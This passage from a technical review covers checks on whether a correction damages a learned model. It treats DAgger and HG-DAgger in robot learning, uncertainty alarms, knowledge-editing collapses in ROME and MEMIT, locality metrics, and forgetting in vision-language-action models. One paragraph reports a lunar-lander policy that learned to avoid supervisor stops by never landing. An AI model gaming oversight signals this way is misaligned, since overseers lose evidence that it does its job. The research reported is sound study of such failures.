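The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the algorithm chooses a policy, and the loss is how much that policy disagrees with the expert on the states the policy itself reached. Regret is the average loss over all rounds minus ε_N, the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, retraining on all the data so far drives regret toward zero over many rounds. The policies' average loss on their own states therefore approaches ε_N, and at least one policy in the sequence must have a loss no higher than that average.

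This argument does not show that each update is harmless. If the first 19 of 20 policies make no errors and the latest disagrees with the expert in 40% of the states it reaches, the average error rate across the sequence is still only 2%.

A policy can even get worse with every update. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) gives an example for a family of algorithms that includes DAgger. The policy is a single number x, used as the action at both steps of a two-step task. The first action moves the system to the state 10x. At the second step, the right action equals the state, and the loss is the squared difference between the state and x. The best policy is x = 0, with a loss of zero.

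Suppose training starts at x = 1. The system reaches state 10, the expert's label is 10, and retraining sets x to 10. The next run reaches state 100, and retraining sets x to 55, the average of the labels 10 and 100. The third update sets x to 220. The cost, 81x², rises from 81 to about 3.9 million over these three updates, although every label is correct and the algorithm keeps all of them. If the factor were below 1 instead of 10, x would converge to zero.

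The example is consistent with the bound because no single x fits the pooled labels well, so ε_N is enormous and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The policy is also unusually crude, since its action cannot depend on the state. A real robot's policy can respond to the state, but the same cause of failure applies. Retraining fits the policy to the states that earlier policies reached, and the update then changes which states it reaches.

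Lee and colleagues point out that the original result compares the policies with one fixed policy that does well on average over past situations. A car that follows lanes well but is poor at avoiding collisions can pass this test. They prefer dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best possible policy for the situations it meets, but no algorithm can keep dynamic regret low in every problem. Neither measure compares the updated policy with the old one, which is the comparison needed for an audit.

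The guarantee also depends on the number of rounds, and an update after one correction is a single round. When each round provides only a few runs, the basic version of the guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to T² log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. For T = 50 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,500 times an unspecified constant. A sharper analysis might reduce the 7,500 to about 150. The game experiments used 20 rounds, so their success is evidence that DAgger works in those games, not a consequence of the theorem.

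DAgger's guarantee therefore depends on its last step, testing the policies and returning the best. Cheng and Boots point out that this step requires either plenty of data in every round or keeping all the policies for a final test, which tempts practitioners to deploy the last policy untested. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), treats newly trained weights as candidates that need validation before release.

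### Letting the human decide when to take over

People find it awkward to label a policy's actions. A driver whose steering wheel has no effect on the car loses the feedback that driving depends on. If the software switches at random between the driver's commands and the policy's, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may start to overcorrect.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human supervisor decide when to take control ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The policy drives until the supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The system stores states and actions only from these takeovers, and trains the next policy on them together with the initial demonstrations and the data from all earlier takeovers.

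Kelly and colleagues do not prove a bound like DAgger's for HG-DAgger. DAgger's proof does not apply because it requires the expert's action in the states each policy reaches, and HG-DAgger has no labels for the states reached while the policy is in control.

HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal. The policy is an ensemble of networks trained for the same task, and their outputs tend to differ where they have little training data. The system computes the variance of each output across the ensemble, squares these variances, adds them and takes the square root. Kelly and colleagues call the result doubt. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

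The system records the doubt at the start of every takeover and sets the alarm threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. It uses only the later takeovers because the policies then were closer to the final one. After 40 takeovers, for example, the threshold would be the average of the last ten values.

### The driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car about every 30 meters, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received its own car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the lane edges and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. It had to weave between the obstacles without leaving the road.

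Behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels. Each method then added about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, though HG-DAgger's last round was smaller because the policy rarely needed correction by then. The simulation test ran every policy through the same eight obstacle layouts and measured collisions and road departures per meter.

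HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than the other two methods on both measures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels had deteriorated. The driver's commands controlled the car in 85% of the steps in the first round but, by the experiment's schedule, in only about 44% in the fifth, so the driver's sense of delay would have grown. They did not test this explanation, and with only eight layouts, the instability could be due to chance. Still, retraining on all the data in every round did not prevent the instability, which was visible because the layouts were repeated.

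HG-DAgger tested the threshold by starting the final policy in states with doubt below or above it. Both groups were drawn from the same range of speeds, headings and positions, so that the high-doubt group would not consist of absurdly dangerous situations.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
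| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The difference is large, but the test may have been easy. The starting positions extended 6 meters to either side of the median, while the two lanes together are 6 meters wide, so some starts were apparently already off the road, in states that are both unfamiliar and bad. In a further test on 40 obstacle layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible value for separating free road from obstacles and off-road areas.

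Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. In about a kilometer of driving per method, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger's had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had neither. They caution that so little driving provides limited statistical evidence. Zero collisions in a kilometer is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometer.

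### What takeovers leave out of the record

All the data that HG-DAgger adds come from situations that a person considered bad. An auditor who tests the updated policy on them will learn whether it handles past failures better, but very little about the ordinary driving that nobody corrected. The initial demonstrations have to represent ordinary driving.

The takeovers are also a distorted record of the failures. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot in three tasks. They used a separately trained expert policy to estimate the value of each state, meaning the prospect of success from there. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Takeovers differed in that the value had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps. People intervened when progress stalled, so the recording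 can begin well after the action that caused the trouble.

The human corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations, and in the same states the robot's final policy chose actions with estimated values at least as high. Sometimes the person and the robot had different plans, such as one grasping an object from the left and the other from the right. An auditor who counts every departure from a recorded correction as damage will therefore reject some harmless or better behavior.

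More corrections also do not always repair the failure that prompted them. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, to a simulated furniture-assembly robot. The corrections mostly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions. When the original demonstrations contained pauses and repeated adjustments, the robot still kept realigning the table leg without inserting it. Its policy used only the two latest camera images, so it had no information about how long it had been trying, and the corrections contained the same kind of behavior.

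The absence of a takeover is weak evidence that the supervisor approves. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models such supervisors as taking over once accumulated error reaches a threshold. If a driver tolerates 50 centimeters of drift, an update that increases the usual drift from 10 to 40 centimeters will not cause a takeover.

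An update may also weaken supervision of the behaviors it damages. *MILE* (2025) assumes that people must decide whether to intervene before the robot acts, so they intervene when their own action seems considerably better than the one they expect from the robot. If this is right, supervisors still base their expectations on the old model after an update, so when a familiar behavior breaks, they have no reason to intervene until they can see the error.

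*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) measures how informative a supervisor is by the difference in task performance between the best and worst policies that avoid interventions as far as possible. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best policy avoids intervention, so a lack of interventions is excellent evidence that the policy is good. If the supervisor objects to just one bad action in one state, many policies avoid intervention, including useless ones. In the paper's lunar lander simulation, the supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground, and one algorithm trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground and never land. A lower takeover rate after an update is therefore not enough to show that the robot still does its job.

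### Retraining on everything compared with one quick update

In both algorithms, the best protection for old behavior is retraining on the old and new data together, a thorough form of rehearsal. In HG-DAgger's first retraining, the 10,000 initial labels made up five sixths of that data. An update that takes gradient steps only on the latest correction includes no old data to protect earlier behavior.

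The experiments on DAgger and HG-DAgger thus provide no evidence that a quick update is safe, and separate experiments are needed to measure how much current robot models forget in one. How well pooling protects existing behaviors also depends on the mix of old and new data. A correction of 50 time steps would make up 0.4% of a pool of 12,000 labels, so developers often give new data extra weight. In the *Reward-DAgger* simulations, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) drew 70% of the training examples from interventions and 30% from the original demonstrations.

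Li and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when a real robot arm needs help, on four tasks with two updates each. After 5 of the 24 updates on pooled data, the measured success rate was lower than before. Each measurement used only 20 attempts, so even the largest drops, from 70% to 55% and from 35% to 20%, could be chance. Li and colleagues measured success only on the task that people were correcting, where an update ought to help most, and not on other tasks.

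### Whether the robot's own uncertainty can reveal damage

In robot-gated methods, software rather than a person decides when to request a takeover. EnsembleDAgger, which preceded HG-DAgger, lets the policy act only while disagreement among the ensemble's members is below a fixed threshold. After an update, an auditor could try measuring this disagreement for the old and updated policies on the same stored states, then inspecting the states where it rose.

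A rise in ensemble disagreement would be worth investigating, but a correction can do damage without causing one. The one-weight network in the earlier example had w = 3. If a second ensemble member has w = 3.2, their outputs for x = 10 are 30 and 32. Both then receive the correction that the output for x = 2 should be 4, with the same step size of 0.05. The weights become 2.6 and 2.72, and the outputs for x = 10 become 26 and 27.2. If the right answer for x = 10 is 30, both outputs are now too low, and the average error has risen from 1 to 3.4 while the disagreement has fallen from 2 to 1.2.

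Even without an update, ensemble disagreement can miss danger, and it can also prompt unnecessary requests for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. The human supervisor saw the need to intervene, but the ensemble's variance gave no warning. In another drive, the variance triggered a request for help on a curve that the trained policy could already handle. These are two selected moments, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

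*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a second signal for familiar states where a small mistake can cause failure, such as moving a utensil close to a person's mouth. A separate network estimates the chance that the current policy will complete the task from a given state, and a low estimate counts as risk. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the estimate is a learned prediction that has to be updated whenever the policy changes, so an auditor would need fresh runs of the updated policy to check it.

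ThriftyDAgger's thresholds can also hide the effect of an update. The operator chooses a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of time steps, and the system sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. If an update doubled the doubt in every state, the recalculated threshold would also double, and the number of alarms would not change. An audit should therefore keep the threshold from before the update.

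Reward-DAgger avoids this by taking its signal from outside the policy. A separate pretrained model estimates task progress from camera images, and the system signals for help when the estimate drops sharply or stops rising for a long time. At its best settings, this alarm reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs) of at least 96% in each of four simulated tasks. Its settings do not depend on the policy's weights, so an auditor can run the old and updated policies under the same alarm and compare how often it sounds.

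The alarm triggers only after something has gone wrong, and it measures only progress. It would probably not trigger for a robot that still finishes the task but now passes too close to a person. It also can't detect damage to a task until someone runs that task, so an auditor who repeats only the corrected task won't learn whether the others were damaged.

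## Experiments that edit one fact at a time

Language models are easier than robots to test for damage outside the corrected task. A researcher can copy a model, change one fact in the copy, question it about other things, and start again from the original for the next fact. Repeating this produces thousands of pairs of models that differ by exactly one correction. These experiments are the closest laboratory match to auditing a single update. The match is not exact because a dataset supplies the corrections, most of the inserted facts are false, and researchers usually edit the model directly with ROME or MEMIT instead of taking gradient steps on a user's complaint.

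### Reliability, generality and locality

Researchers normally give an editing method three scores. Reliability, or efficacy, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, is the share of questions that the edit should not affect and that the edited model still handles correctly.

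Most of the questions come from two datasets. One, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and answers based on Wikipedia, such as who designed Villa Kampen. In the version that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME, each of 10,000 records contains a fact to insert, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Locality is the edited model's accuracy on the unrelated facts. GPT-2 XL scored only 24.2% on them before any edit, so the test can detect damage only on the quarter or so that the model could already answer.

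CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements, each of which the unedited model gives a lower probability than the truth. Its scores compare two probabilities. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the locality test with an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tester then asks where Mike, another employee of the Illinois institute, works. The model passes if it still gives the Illinois institute a higher probability than the Massachusetts one, even if it now gives other answers a higher probability than both.

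Meng and colleagues reported that ROME inserted 99.8% of the zsRE facts into GPT-2 XL. Plain fine-tuning of a single layer inserted 99.6%, so the insertion rate hardly distinguishes a careful method from a crude one. On CounterFact, ROME achieved both generality and locality, while other methods gave up one for the other. Meng and colleagues also reported that MEMIT could handle about 100 times as many edits as other approaches, with "excellent" specificity, though some kinds of fact were harder to edit without affecting others.

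A successful edit is not evidence that the model's other behaviors are undamaged. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found no noticeable correlation across editing methods between reliability (whether the edit corrects its target fact) and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same), and it judged locality unsatisfactory for all but two methods. One of the two was in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Even this method's locality on Llama3-8B was nearly 80% for questions about places but only about 50% for questions about art.

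The reliability score can also overstate what an edit achieved. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted zsRE facts as answers to questions, then tested the same facts as sentences to complete. About 70% of the successful edits failed this test. One edited model answered that Martha Neumark was born in 1904, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

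### Single edits that wrecked a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that one edit can destroy a model, a danger these scores had not revealed for two years. After they used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model no longer wrote coherent text.

To find out how common this was, Yang and colleagues applied every CounterFact edit separately, each to a fresh copy of the original model. Running a full set of benchmarks after each edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts human-written text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. They calculated perplexity on 50 English sentences and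 counted a value above 1,000 as a collapse.

ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b. It caused none in GPT-J on zsRE. The edits that caused collapses looked ordinary, such as one that changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. Yang and colleagues then ran three standard tests on the worst case for each model.

| Model | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Choosing a sentence ending (HellaSwag) | Predicting a last word (LAMBADA) | Perplexity |
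|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before | 70.8% | 40.0% | 44.6% | 68 |
| GPT-2 XL, after one edit | 52.7% | 25.7% | 0.0% | 179,838 |
| GPT-J, before | 75.4% | 49.5% | 61.4% | 50 |
| GPT-J, after one edit | 51.9% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 184,391 |
| Llama2-7b, before | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% | 37 |
| Llama2-7b, after one edit | 50.9% | 26.1% | 0.1% | 7,751 |

Random guessing scores 50%, 25% and 0% on the three tests, so the models had no measurable ability left on any of them. The perplexities of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are even worse than chance. Both models choose among roughly 50,000 tokens, so giving each token the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 50,000. The damaged models exceeded that because they gave high probability to wrong tokens.

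In at least one case, the usual locality score did not reflect the damage. An edit that changed the maker of the product Motion from Apple to Microsoft left GPT-2 XL with a perplexity of 6,274.74 and near-random answers on PIQA, yet its locality was a perfect 1. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, left perplexity almost unchanged at 68.38, but locality was 0. Yang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the small number of locality questions and the simplicity of the task, which only requires completing a few tokens. A score for repetitive text also failed to distinguish the two models, at 612 for the damaged one and 643 for the healthy one.

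The Vanderbilt result may not be an error, though. The edit could have changed the model's answers about other institutions in Nashville, and neither PIQA nor perplexity on 50 general sentences would detect that. Locality and perplexity measure different kinds of damage, so a good score on one does not make up for a bad score on the other.

The collapses had escaped notice partly because they are rare. With 85 collapses in 21,919 edits, about one edit in 258 is fatal to GPT-J. The probability that a random sample of 100 edits contains no such case is

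(1 − 85/21,919)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68

A researcher would need 771 random edits for a 95% chance of including at least one that causes a collapse, and about 3,100 for Llama2-7b. Collapses also barely change average scores. Even if every collapse reduced locality from 100% to zero, the average over all edits would fall by only 0.4 points. A method's average score therefore gives an operator little assurance about the update they are about to deploy.

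### Perplexity as a cheap alarm

Yang and colleagues propose measuring perplexity after every edit. To check that perplexity reflects a model's ability, they produced edited versions of each model at 23 levels of perplexity, from normal to about 50,000, and ran the standard tests on all of them. Higher perplexity went with lower scores in every test. Measuring perplexity requires no answer key, and doing so on 50 sentences takes far less time than running a benchmark.

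Their perplexity threshold of 1,000 is much too high for an audit. In another experiment, they applied 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama2-7b one after another with MEMIT. Perplexity rose only from 37 to 100, but the model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. An alarm set to a relative increase in perplexity, such as 10% over the old model, would have detected the damage.

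No perplexity threshold would catch narrow damage. Fifty sentences of the average length in their collection contain about 1,150 words. Suppose each word is one token, and an edit makes one of them 1,000 times less probable. The average negative logarithm rises by ln(1,000)/1,150, or 0.006, and GPT-2 XL's perplexity rises from 68.4 to 68.8. Yet the edit might have erased all the model's information about that word's subject. The sentences are also all in English, so the measurement cannot reveal damage to the model's performance in other languages. Perplexity is good for detecting a ruined model, but an auditor should not take a stable perplexity as evidence of anything more than that the model isn't ruined.

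### Why only certain edits failed

The collapses came from the error in the released ROME code, which used the subject's averaged key in some places and its plain key in others. This could bring the denominator of the update formula close to zero. The code made the same mistake in every edit, but fewer than 1% of the edits caused a collapse.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two groups in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. For GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 in ordinary edits and 0.04 in fatal ones. In nearly all the fatal cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by". The published counts imply that 76 of the 77 edits that wrecked GPT-2 XL also wrecked GPT-J.

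The position matters because each token in these models can use information only from the tokens before it. The first token has none before it, and its internal representation is very different from that of the same word later in a text. In the averaged key, random text precedes the subject, so the subject is never first. When the subject comes first in the prompt, the plain key therefore has little in common with the averaged key, and the denominator is close to zero. When the researchers put random text before the subjects of fatal edits, the plain key became normal. They found nothing unusual about the first token in the encoder of T5, where every token can use information from all the others.

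Llama models put a special marker at the start of every text, which protects them from this failure. When the researchers removed the marker, the Llama models collapsed too. The 21 cases in Llama2-7b have a different, unknown cause. Their subjects end in a period, like the musician Call Cobbs, Jr., and the same edits did not harm four other models.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapses. For the edits that had made GPT-2 XL collapse, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. But only 5% of these edits now succeeded, because a user's question normally begins with the subject and so produces the other key. Locality was 97%, but an edit that changes almost nothing easily scores high on locality. Adding random text before the question restored success to 100%, but only 17% of paraphrases then gave the new answer. The repair still helps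 an operator, because it replaces a dangerous failure with a mild one that the operator can detect immediately by asking the corrected question again.

### What remains after the repair

The repaired method, r-ROME, also improved edits that had never been fatal. Gupta and colleagues applied 5,000 CounterFact edits separately to GPT-J with the original and the repaired code. Locality rose from 75.8% to 80.6%. Collapses affect about 0.4% of edits and can account for at most 0.4 points of this gain, so the faulty code was probably doing milder damage in many other cases. In GPT-2 XL, the gain was only 0.6 points. (The original code's score is exactly 75.8% for both models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

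The remaining 19.4% of failures on GPT-J are not all damage, because the unedited model would also fail some of the questions. A better test counts only answers that were right before the edit and wrong afterward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a test on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They tested five editing methods, applying each edit alone. For each edited fact, they collected nearby facts that should stay the same, such as an athlete's nationality when the edit changes the athlete's team. On average, 65% of these nearby facts went from right to wrong. The figure was 66% for both ROME and MEMIT, and 71% for AlphaEdit, despite AlphaEdit's guarantee for a sample of stored keys.

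These losses are far larger than CounterFact suggests, probably because the questions differ. CounterFact's neighboring facts concern other subjects, while Huang and colleagues include other facts about the same subject, whose keys are nearly the same as the edited fact's key. They also found more losses where the keys of the facts to be preserved were close together, though this is only a correlation. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because GPT-J could lose 71% only if it answered at least that share of the questions correctly before the edit, so the facts were probably not a random selection of its knowledge.

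Editing one fact harms general language ability much less in newer models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured average perplexity on Wikipedia text after single ROME edits.

| Model | Before | After one ROME edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 17.80 | 44.51 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 9.46 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 7.43 | 8.07 |

The GPT-2 XL average is a poor guide to a typical edit, because one collapse with a perplexity of 27,000 among 1,000 undamaged models would produce about the same figure. Holmov and colleagues observed collapses, some with perplexities above one million, so the old failure still occurred in practice two years after its diagnosis.

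They also found that edits hide old facts without erasing them. An edit strengthens a signal that later layers attend to at the expense of the original fact. The researchers searched for weights that many edits depend on. Setting the same 10% of the edited layer's weights to zero reversed 82% of the GPT-2 XL edits they had not used in the search. A later update that changes those weights might therefore undo many earlier corrections at once.

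### Measuring the shift in the whole distribution

Scoring locality answers as right or wrong has weaknesses that better questions cannot remove. Liu and colleagues gave 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct and had another language model compare its responses with the official answers. Only 33% of the responses agreed, and 0.5% of those matched the official wording, since the model might write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

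Many researchers avoid the wording problem with teacher forcing. The tester feeds the official answer to the model one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. Once it has received "Massachusetts", a model can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the person in the question. The unedited Llama3 scored 40.6% on questions it knew the answer to and 37.6% on questions it didn't. Because these scores are so close, teacher forcing is unlikely to detect when an edit has made a model lose knowledge.

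The alternative is to drop the official answers and compare the old model's probabilities with the updated model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_updated)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

A simplified example treats each possible answer to the question about where Mike works as one token. Before the edit, the model gives the Illinois institute 70%, the Massachusetts institute 5% and a third university 25%. After the edit, the probabilities are 30%, 25% and 45%. The model now gives a wrong answer, the third university, but it still ranks Illinois above Massachusetts and passes the CounterFact test. The KL divergence is 0.37, a clear shift.

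Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure to locality testing in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They also placed text about the edited fact before unrelated questions, and the edited models' answers shifted toward the inserted fact. The standard CounterFact test, which presents each question alone, had missed this weakness in ROME and MEMIT. Real conversations are more like the test with added text, because a user who has just corrected a model often asks about something else next.

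Liu and colleagues compared the measures by varying how strongly an editing method protects old associations, which λ controls in MEMIT. The usual locality scores responded only weakly to this setting, while the distribution-based scores followed it closely. This is partly expected, because λ penalizes changes inside the model and the KL divergence measures their effect on the output.

An auditor can compute the KL divergence on any prompts, including an operator's own logs, without knowing the right answers. But it measures any change, whether or not the change is harmful. If a model starts its answer with "Massachusetts" where it used to write "MIT", the divergence is large even though the answer is no worse. Improvements also produce a divergence. The measure is most useful for ranking thousands of prompts by how much the update affected them, so that people can inspect the most affected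 ones.

### From one edit to thousands

Apart from the 107 MEMIT edits, the experiments so far on locality and collapse involve single edits. Deployed models would receive many updates in succession, and Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli studied this by applying up to 2,000 CounterFact edits to the same model.

With ROME, new edits almost always succeeded until the model suddenly broke down, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit. It then lost its earlier edits and its ability to do other tasks. Most of this damage came from single edits rather than accumulation. When the researchers applied the last edit before the breakdown to a fresh model, that model broke down too. At a rate of one such fact in 258, a random sequence of 1,000 facts has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

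With MEMIT, by contrast, GPT-J broke down after about 1,400 edits in a sequence of 2,000, and the edit that triggered the breakdown did no such harm to a fresh model. The edited layers had drifted so far from their original weights that one more change was enough to break the model. A correction that passed an audit on the released model may therefore break the same model after a year of edits, so the audit has to test the correction on the weights it will change.

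Both methods also caused a slow decline before the breakdown. Gupta and colleagues' test of the repaired ROME code shows how large this decline was, because they applied the same 5,000 facts to GPT-J in both ways.

| Code and procedure | New fact preferred | Also in paraphrases | Neighboring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, each edit alone | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Repaired, each edit alone | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
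| Original, 5,000 in sequence | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Repaired, 5,000 in sequence | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

Each test compares two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. After 5,000 repaired edits, the right answer's average lead over the inserted one had shrunk from 26 percentage points to 0.16, so the model barely favored true statements over false ones about the neighboring subjects.

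The fall from 80.6% to 59.5% averages 0.004 percentage points per edit, which no test of a single update could detect. An operator who compares each updated model only with the previous one could approve all 5,000 updates and end up with a badly damaged model. Also comparing each model with a fixed earlier version would reveal the decline.

Newer methods have not solved this. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted 3,000 CounterFact facts into Llama3-8B-Instruct with several methods. They define locality as agreement with the model's answers before editing, so the unedited model scores 100%.

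| Method | Reliability | Locality | General benchmarks (62.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF (fine-tuning) | 99.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD (fine-tuning) | 99.7% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

Benchmark averages can miss changes caused by an edit. With UltraEdit, the average over tests of mathematics, knowledge, sentiment and translation fell by barely a point, while 94% of the answers to the locality questions changed. KLOD stops training on a new answer once its probability reaches 85%, and it penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens. This reduced the KL divergence at the answers to unrelated prompts from 10.1 with LocFT-BF to 1.1. KLOD still changed more than half of the CounterFact locality answers, and the model gave the new fact in response to fewer paraphrased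 prompts (47% compared with 56%). On zsRE, KLOD's locality was 86%, so the result depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose.

### Edited weights and add-on memories

An operator can also store corrections in an additional memory and leave most of the network unchanged. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, compared this approach with weight editing on medical facts. They used 283 findings from recent cancer trials, each stating whether one treatment was better than, worse than or equivalent to another. They gave these to five models of four or eight billion weights in 48 weekly batches, so the results concern hundreds of updates rather than one. They also asked the updated models about a different condition in the same branch of oncology, to check whether they had kept related knowledge.

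MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the two methods that edit weights directly, caused large losses of neighboring knowledge and general ability. They also made the corrections poorly, as accuracy on the updated facts rose by only 21 percentage points with MEMIT and fell by 9 with AlphaEdit. Three methods that use add-on memories, GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE, left knowledge of neighboring facts almost unchanged.

GRACE has good locality because it stores each correction separately and retrieves it only when an input closely resembles the original one. Accuracy rose by 46 points on the exact question but by only 0.5 on a paraphrase. A correction this narrow will rarely do harm, but it will also rarely help a doctor who phrases the question differently. MEMOIR gained 60 points on the exact question and 51 on paraphrases, with little effect on neighboring facts, but it lost much of the gain from its earlier corrections.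 In a separate retention test, accuracy rose by 48 points immediately after an update, but only 16 of those points remained later.

An additional memory does not always protect general abilities either. WISE reduced the models' underlying competence by 10% and their compliance with requested formats by 11%, more than ordinary continued training did. Continued training gained 36 points on paraphrases, fewer than MEMOIR, but when the question named the two treatments in reverse order, it gained 19 points to MEMOIR's 14. Continued training also mildly damaged neighboring facts and caused some forgetting of earlier updates.

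The advantage of add-on memories may also depend on the subject. Thede and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on two models with general facts from Wikidata, a public database. MEMIT, the weight editor that did so much damage in oncology, reduced accuracy on neighboring facts by 1.9 points, about the same as the 2.2 points for MEMOIR, the add-on memory. An operator therefore cannot assume that a locality score from one field will hold in another.

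## Experiments on what robots keep after learning from interventions

The most useful experiment for someone auditing a robot's update would be one in which a person corrects the robot on one task, software updates the policy, and researchers test the updated policy on other tasks. None of the eight experiments compared in this section includes all three steps. Three teach a robot a series of new tasks and retest the earlier ones, but they use complete demonstrations instead of corrections. Four use human corrections but measure success only on the corrected task. The eighth repairs a single failure and then tests 15 other tasks, but it takes place in simulation and derives the repair from a reworded instruction.

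### Forgetting in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations. The same network can stack bowls, fold towels and press buttons on request.

Published results on how much VLAs forget seem to contradict each other. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained two VLAs, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, in sequence on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. On average, GR00T lost 2.7 percentage points of success on earlier tasks and Pi0 gained 1.6. Three smaller policies without pretraining lost between 12.7 and 24.5 points. He, Sun and colleagues (2026),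 in *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence*, also trained a VLA on ten LIBERO tasks in sequence, but reported an average forgetting rate of 76.8%. After the last task, their robot succeeded in 78% of attempts at that task and in no attempts at the other nine.

Most of the difference comes from rehearsal, which means mixing old data into new training. Liu, Kim and colleagues added 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about 20% of that task's data, when training on each new task. The 76.8% figure comes from training without any old data. Each group also tested the other's condition, and *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, May 2026) tested both on physical robot arms. In the table, a negative loss is an improvement.

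| Experiment | Points lost on earlier tasks without rehearsal | Points lost with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0, two sets of simulated tasks (Liu, Kim and colleagues) | 69.6 and 56.2 | −0.7 and −7.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, the same two sets (Liu, Kim and colleagues) | 75.2 and 75.8 | 0.4 and 8.2 |
| Ten simulated tasks (He and colleagues) | 76.8 | 19.6 |
| Five real tasks with one arm (Zhu and colleagues) | 81.0 | −1.5 |
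| Five real tasks with two arms (Zhu and colleagues) | 68.6 | −1.9 |

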